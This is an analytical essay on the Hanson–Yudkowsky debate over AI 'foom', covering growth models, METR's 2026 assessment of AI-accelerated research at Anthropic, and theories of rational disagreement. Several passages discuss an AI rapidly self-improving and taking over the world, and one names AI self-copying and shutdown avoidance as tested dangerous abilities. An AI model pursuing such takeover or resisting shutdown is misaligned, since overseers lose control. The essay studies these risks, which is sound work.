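At p = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and growth is exponential, which Hanson regarded as normal. Successive doublings get faster if p is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. Hanson's muting effects lower p. They would include the remaining problems getting harder as the easy ones are solved, and experiments taking as long as before. Yudkowsky's earlier model, dy/dt = e^y, eventually grows faster than this one does at any fixed p.

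All three versions are recursive because capability feeds back into its own growth, so showing that AI helps to build AI does not settle the dispute. The length of a time unit also matters. If it were one day, ordinary exponential growth would cover twenty orders of magnitude in 46 days. Because y could describe either one machine or the whole world economy, even a high value of p leaves Hanson's question about locality open.

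### The rematch, AlphaGo Zero and a scorecard

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. They debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species because each project mostly wrote its own code and took little from the others. Hanson compared intelligence to New York City, which is good because of thousands of little things rather than any one of them. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

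Under questioning from the audience, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a faster jump is more likely to be local if all other speeds stay the same. They disagreed about leaks, with Hanson saying that firms in every industry try to keep secrets and fail, so no team gets very far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency does keep its secrets. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson attributed the shift partly to contrarians usually winning such debates.

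In a summary a few days later, Hanson set aside the advantages of silicon and self-modifiable code because every competing AI team would have them. This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky's comparison of neurons with transistors, which gives reason to expect AIs to surpass people but not to expect one AI to surpass the rest. Hanson also attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to culture, which gives little benefit until a species has enough language and contact to pass discoveries on.

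In 2013 Hanson softened his argument from history. He called past jumps in growth a useful but weak guide, and granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be something new. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth had undergone a sudden and lasting acceleration only three times. He thought most of the concepts used in the debate should come from economics "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

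The two returned to the argument in October 2017, after Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became stronger at Go than its predecessors by playing against itself, without studying human games. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky took this as evidence that architecture matters more than content, since the program played better without centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson answered that an excellent tool for one narrow task is little evidence of how many tools a general intelligence needs. Go is also unusually well suited to self-play, because a computer can generate unlimited practice games and determine the winner of each with certainty.

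In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, reviewed the predictions in the debate ebook that events had already tested and scored Hanson a little ahead. The contributor allowed that other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. One of Hanson's best predictions was his 2011 claim that most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to have trouble trading what they knew, and the contributor counted it against him that what one neural network learns is easy to reuse in another.

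Commenters disputed several of these scores. One argued that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Another thought the review had been too kind to Hanson, whose admiration for Cyc implied that each skill would need its own engineering. On hardware, a third suggested that researchers in 2008 would have found today's algorithms more useful than today's chips. Others concluded that if people still disagree about how a prediction turned out, it was too vague to score.

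Deep learning fits neither side of Hanson's distinction. It uses a fairly simple and general learning method, as Yudkowsky hoped, but the method absorbs a huge amount of human writing, the sort of content Hanson thought decisive. Yudkowsky has said that deep learning scaled faster and earlier than in the scenario he had argued for with Hanson. That supports his belief that capability can rise steeply, but the early gains came from human researchers using more data and hardware, not from an AI rewriting itself.

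### AI research done with AI

By 2026 there was something closer to the self-growth Hanson had asked to see. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

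METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4.

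METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If these figures are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. So the loop exists, but people are still part of it, since METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

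A doubled rate is not enough to determine p. One would also have to know whether each further gain in AI speeds up research by more or less than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That would be the most important finding for Hanson's objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgment.

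One public comparison suggests some muting. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Eight times the code with roughly twice the progress is about what one would expect if other steps were holding research back, though the two figures measure different things over different periods.

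The acceleration also has a rival explanation. In a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that progress in OpenAI's models had also sped up twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These are trained by reward, a method called reinforcement learning, to work through problems at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and looked similar, with a steady rate before it and a faster steady rate after it, so it might be the same one-off gain arriving late.

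Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also places the wider acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, and finds no acceleration on one of its four measures. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. These findings make it hard to credit AI with 80% from the public curves alone. METR saw more than the public curves, but its figure was a guess with substantial uncertainty.

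Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins, has changed more sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

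A bend like that could be the start of a foom or the clearing of a research backlog, and a few months of models are not enough to tell which. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If gw is right, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep making it steeper.

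Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss has also broken its trend while two capability indices have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

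None of this is yet the jump Yudkowsky described, but the people measuring it take the possibility seriously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz also quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nearly automates it fully by the end of that year.

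### Whether one developer can pull away

So far the evidence on locality favours Hanson. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's speedup in 2024 let it overtake its rivals and dominate for a while, but then Anthropic sped up and took the lead. A developer that doubled its rate of progress therefore did not keep its advantage for long, at least among the models on public indices. If both speedups came from reasoning models, the key advance spread from one company to another, much as Hanson said innovations do.

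The leading projects are also run by large companies and watched by outside evaluators and governments, unlike the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described at Jane Street. But he had predicted a foom only above a threshold, and if nobody has crossed it yet, both men would predict the close race seen in 2026. That race counts against the idea that a modest lead in AI research already compounds strongly enough to shut everyone else out.

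How long a lead lasts also depends on what the companies keep secret. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers, and in the posts Mowshowitz collects, Peter Wildeford points out that the companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Public comparisons could therefore miss a growing gap. Yudkowsky's two-year foom would need this kind of secrecy, though hiding a method for a few months is much easier than hiding an AI that is overtaking the world.

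AI companies are also sharing some information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures while acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. Hanson had suggested in "Wrapping Up" that developers who feared being left behind could share certain kinds of information. The two companies have shared how fast they are progressing, which helps them watch each other but does not tell a rival how to catch up.

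## The debate as an example of failed agreement

In December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had none of this later evidence and were still trying to work out why they disagreed. On 9 December, the day after Yudkowsky's post, Hanson made his own attempt in "Two Visions of Heritage". He described each man's view of history, but Yudkowsky did not recognise the one attributed to him.

In Hanson's view, people inherit a huge stock of innovations layered in their cells, their minds and their habits of hunting, farming and industry. Competition produced most of these innovations piece by piece, and they carry values as well as beliefs. Newer layers grow faster than older ones, so people move to them when they can. They gave up hunting for farming, and within a century they might give up biological brains for ems. Hanson expected beliefs and values to keep changing along the way.

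Hanson called Yudkowsky's picture "a grand inspiring saga". In it, a blind creator, evolution, produces creatures who can see and love. A team of geniuses, probably alive today, then designs an AI that takes over the world with little warning. The AI reinvents everything from scratch and has little use for earlier culture. The universe turns out well or becomes a horror depending on whether the team told the AI to love the right things.

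Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think this represented his views "even poorly". Hanson promised to correct any errors he pointed out, but Yudkowsky listed none in the published exchange. Instead, he asked what Hanson valued that would still exist in a future where hardly anyone shared his values. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He suggested, as an example of a change he could accept, that ems might be only mildly upset at dying if recent copies of them lived on.

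Aumann's theorem requires people to have common knowledge of their probabilities for the same event, but not to understand each other's reasons. If one person misstates the other's claim, they can end up judging different events. Hanson was judging a foom that took about a week, while Yudkowsky would also have counted one that took two years. Their probabilities were not common knowledge either, because Hanson had only guessed at Yudkowsky's.

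A bad restatement also damages trust. If Hanson could not describe Yudkowsky's argument, Yudkowsky had reason to think that Hanson's probability left it out.

### A coin and a discount

Yudkowsky took up the question of trust on 10 December in "The Mechanics of Disagreement". In his example (names added), Ann tells Ben she is 80% confident that a fair coin came up heads. Since a fair coin starts at even odds, Ben can infer that Ann has evidence favouring heads by 4:1. Ben replies that he now puts heads at 25%, or odds of 1:3. If he counted Ann's evidence in full, his own must be 1:12, because 4:1 multiplied by 1:12 gives 4:12, or 1:3. If Ann trusts Ben's reasoning and their evidence is independent, she should accept his 25%.

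But Ben may have given Ann's evidence less weight than she did. Suppose Ann first judged her arguments to be worth 40:1, then reduced that to 4:1 to allow for her own irrationality. Ben thinks she should have reduced it to 2:1. His reply of 25% then implies that his own evidence is only 1:6. If Ann still believes 4:1 was right, she combines it with his 1:6 and ends at 40%.

| | Ann's evidence | Ben's evidence | Combined odds | Chance of heads |
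|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben trusts Ann fully | 4:1 | 1:12 | 4:12 | 25% |
| Ben discounts Ann further | 2:1 | 1:6 | 2:6 | 25% |
| Ann rejects the further discount | 4:1 | 1:6 | 4:6 | 40% |

Yudkowsky gave the last figure as 57% in both the original post and the ebook, which looks like a slip. A probability of 57% corresponds to odds of 4:3, which Ann would get by multiplying her odds of 4:1 by Ben's announced odds of 1:3. That counts some of her evidence twice, because Ben had already included it.

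With the corrected figure, Ann's odds are twice Ben's, the same factor by which they differ on the value of her evidence. New evidence about the coin that they both read the same way would multiply their odds equally, so Ann's would still be twice Ben's. To close the gap, they would have to agree about Ann's judgement.

The same arithmetic applies to the foom debate. Hanson put his own probability below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 10%, which makes their odds differ by a factor of at least 11. Fairly moderate distrust on both sides could produce an elevenfold gap by itself. If each man undervalued the other's evidence by a factor of about 3.3, the two discounts would multiply to about 11.

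Yudkowsky warned against treating agreement as a trade in which each side makes concessions. He thought people should change their beliefs only to improve their own picture of the world. In practice, he argued, would-be rationalists fail to agree because they end up arguing about who is discounting whom too heavily. He wrote that at that level the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

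Yudkowsky still saw three ways to justify continuing to disagree. The other person's arguments might be clearly flawed, since no amount of trust should convince anyone that rocks fall upward. The other person might clearly have failed to take in one's own arguments. Or they might clearly trust themselves too much, while one discounts both sides fairly. Yudkowsky insisted on the word "clearly" because creationists use all three justifications against scientists. He suggested that one should perhaps not be confident about a failure that outside observers can't see.

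Hanson found a gap in this. Suppose Ben believes that Ann would keep disagreeing with him only if one of these conditions clearly applied to him. When she does keep disagreeing, he should conclude that one applies and back down. If he doesn't, he must not believe this about her. The conditions can therefore excuse continued disagreement only between people who don't trust each other to apply them properly.

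In the comments, Hal Finney asked whether Yudkowsky and someone like Hanson would agree in a simpler test, where they gave no arguments and only took turns stating their probabilities, perhaps about which of two films would earn more. This is close to the situation in Aumann's theorem, but the foom debate consisted almost entirely of arguments. Finney also repeated his view that nobody can agree to disagree respectfully. Another reader answered that people may differ in their priors or in how they reason, and that a disagreement can be honest if nobody knows how to resolve these differences. Hanson replied that one can always move towards the other person's opinion, and that he felt entitled to call refusing to do so irrational if it made one less accurate on average.

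### Whether such disagreements are honest

Four years before the debate, Cowen and Hanson had argued that most disagreements are dishonest. They called a disagreement honest when both sides respect each other's relevant abilities and regard each other's stated opinions as sincere best estimates. They found that Aumann's result holds under much weaker assumptions than his. For example, if people are slightly unsure that they heard each other correctly, their opinions can differ only slightly. The result also holds for people with many biases, as long as some clear-headed part of them treats the rest of their mind as an unreliable source. It fails if their priors differ, and theorists disagree about which differences in priors are rational.

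Cowen and Hanson therefore asked an easier question, whether people meet the standards they apply to others. People complain when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager gives himself the important sales presentation. Yet 94% of professors in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half the sociologists in another expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

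Human DNA is too short to encode opinions on every topic people argue about, but it could encode a general belief that one reasons better than other people. Mood and the way someone first hears a question would then be enough to start endless disputes. On this account, most people who disagree are sincere, but they break a rule they enforce on others and hide the violation from themselves.

The paper also estimates how many people avoid this fault. If one person in ten thousand avoided it, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have stopped having such disagreements. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart from possible cases among cult members and fans. This is weak evidence, because two people who always end up agreeing attract little attention.

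Their other test is more useful here. If two people reason as the theory requires, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own last one. Anyone who followed the foom debate could have predicted that Hanson's next estimate would be lower than Yudkowsky's. Cowen and Hanson had already noticed that academics who accept the theory still disagree, even with one another. They took this as a sign that most people, when forced to choose, put other goals ahead of the truth.

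Some philosophers reach a similar view about disagreement without Aumann's mathematics. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who have long been equally good at splitting restaurant bills in their heads. One night, one friend calculates that they owe $43 each and the other calculates $45. Christensen argues that both should then consider the two answers about equally likely.

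He also imagines two doctors who have the same evidence. One assigns a 65% probability to the simpler theory of a patient's illness, and the other assigns 65% to the theory that fits the data slightly better. Christensen argues that the first doctor can't call the two judgements equally reasonable and still order an excruciating treatment based on her own. Hanson and Yudkowsky were much like the doctors, since they gave different weights to the historical record and to a causal account of minds. Unlike the friends in the restaurant, they had no record of similar cases to show that they were equally reliable.

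Yudkowsky later argued against a general rule of deferring to others. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he considered the advice that people who think they reason unusually well should assume they are only as reliable as the average person who thinks so. He objected that this ignores evidence people have about their own reasoning, such as having studied common biases and practised correcting them. In his example, a superintelligent AI that followed the advice would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because everyone before it who believed they were far more intelligent than a human was wrong.

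Yudkowsky did defer to some people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (costs that can't be recovered). She wanted to find volunteers and improvise a lesson, while he wanted to write a careful script. After two months of work, the script failed. He was struck that Salamon had understood his reasons, still disagreed and turned out to be right. He concluded that she was about as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her. The foom debate had no outcome that could have taught him the same about Hanson.

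Hanson moved partway towards his position after rereading the book. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he describes his wife waking him to say that he is snoring, which he often denies while half asleep. She can safely disagree with him because she knows how sleep impairs his judgement. Hanson now thinks that people with ordinary expertise may reject a consensus only if they can identify something about the topic that strongly impairs most people's thinking. He exempts specialists who know nearly as much as anyone but can't easily prove it, because other people aren't listening to them.

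The exception fits Yudkowsky's 2008 dispute with mainstream AI researchers fairly well, but not his dispute with Hanson, who spent weeks reading and answering him.

### How others have used the case

The debate has since become an example of how long deep disagreements take to resolve. Raemon, who works on LessWrong, wrote in *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* in 2019 that the debate "didn't really resolve". Raemon concluded that people who see a subject in fundamentally different ways should often expect to need years to resolve a disagreement, because complex views take a long time to explain and longer to absorb. A bad first explanation can put people off, a good one may have to come at the right moment, and some people can't change their minds until those around them do. But Raemon also thought the wider argument over a sudden takeoff had progressed, largely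 because the AI researcher Paul Christiano had restated it in a way that helped people stop talking past each other.

A commenter objected that the debate's failure is weak evidence of how hard the question was. The commenter argued that the method was at fault if Yudkowsky made solid arguments and Hanson answered with interesting contrarian points because he thought that was the purpose of debating. The general point is fair, but the commenter gave no evidence for this description of Hanson. The description also resembles the excuses Yudkowsky had warned about, and Hanson's supporters could easily say the same of Yudkowsky. Another commenter thought people leave disagreements unresolved because they have little incentive to resolve them.

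In 2021, after his own long discussions with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared them to the foom debate. He thought that in both, different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited what the participants could achieve by arguing about AI itself. He recommended that people stop debating Yudkowsky's view and try to inhabit it deeply enough to derive his conclusions for themselves.

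Christiano guessed, more specifically, that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all plausible futures. On this account, when someone describes a future that breaks one of these regularities, Yudkowsky sees an obvious error, while the other person thinks the scenario is unlikely only because all detailed scenarios are. This would also describe the exchange over self-improvement fairly well.

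The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a much more organised debate of this kind, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

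The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But many participants did not credit the discussions for their changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

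Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so better restatements might not have brought agreement in the foom debate either. The groups' underlying disagreement also resembled the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and took as their starting point the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. The comparison is limited because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed strongly and asked them about catastrophe rather than local takeoff.

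The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces the disagreements mainly to different causal models and forecasts rather than to moral differences. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have a mixed record. Among the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

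### Which explanation fits

The foom debate is a failed agreement in the ordinary sense, since Hanson and Yudkowsky believed they ought to agree and didn't. It doesn't refute Aumann's theorem, because it never met the theorem's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that practical disputes often don't meet them, because people may have different priors and it can be hard to make their honest probabilities common knowledge.

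Different priors could explain the disagreement, but they may not justify it. Hanson started from the record of shared economic growth and Yudkowsky from a theory of optimisation, and the two groups in 2023 divided in a similar way. But by Hanson's own argument about the origins of priors, if an economist and an AI theorist realise that their starting points came from the careers they happened to choose, neither has a good reason to prefer his own.

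Ngo's experience supports the idea that some of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's reasons were hard to put into words. That alone should not have stopped them from agreeing, because a trusted person's probability estimate is evidence even if they can't explain it. Unspoken reasons prevent agreement when the listener also doubts the speaker's judgement.

Yudkowsky had acknowledged in November that this doubt was mutual. The coin arithmetic also shows that moderate distrust on both sides would be enough to produce the gap. But distrust can't fully explain the gap, since each man probably came to doubt the other partly because of what the other said about foom.

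Motives for refusing to concede are harder to assess. Both men were arguing in public, and a reader asked whether either could concede a point without losing status. They conceded some smaller points about growth models, but neither gave way on the main question. Cowen and Hanson's theory of self-deception would predict this, though two people with sincere and well-considered views might have done the same.

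Hanson and Yudkowsky made few testable predictions, which helps to explain why the distrust lasted. Fifteen years later, readers of the 2023 review still could not agree on how to score the two men's claims. Following Hanson's own rule, "test near, apply far", the two could each have made several dozen short-term forecasts about AI and compared the results. This would have given them something like the record Christensen's friends had with restaurant bills. It might still not have settled a question about the far future. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.
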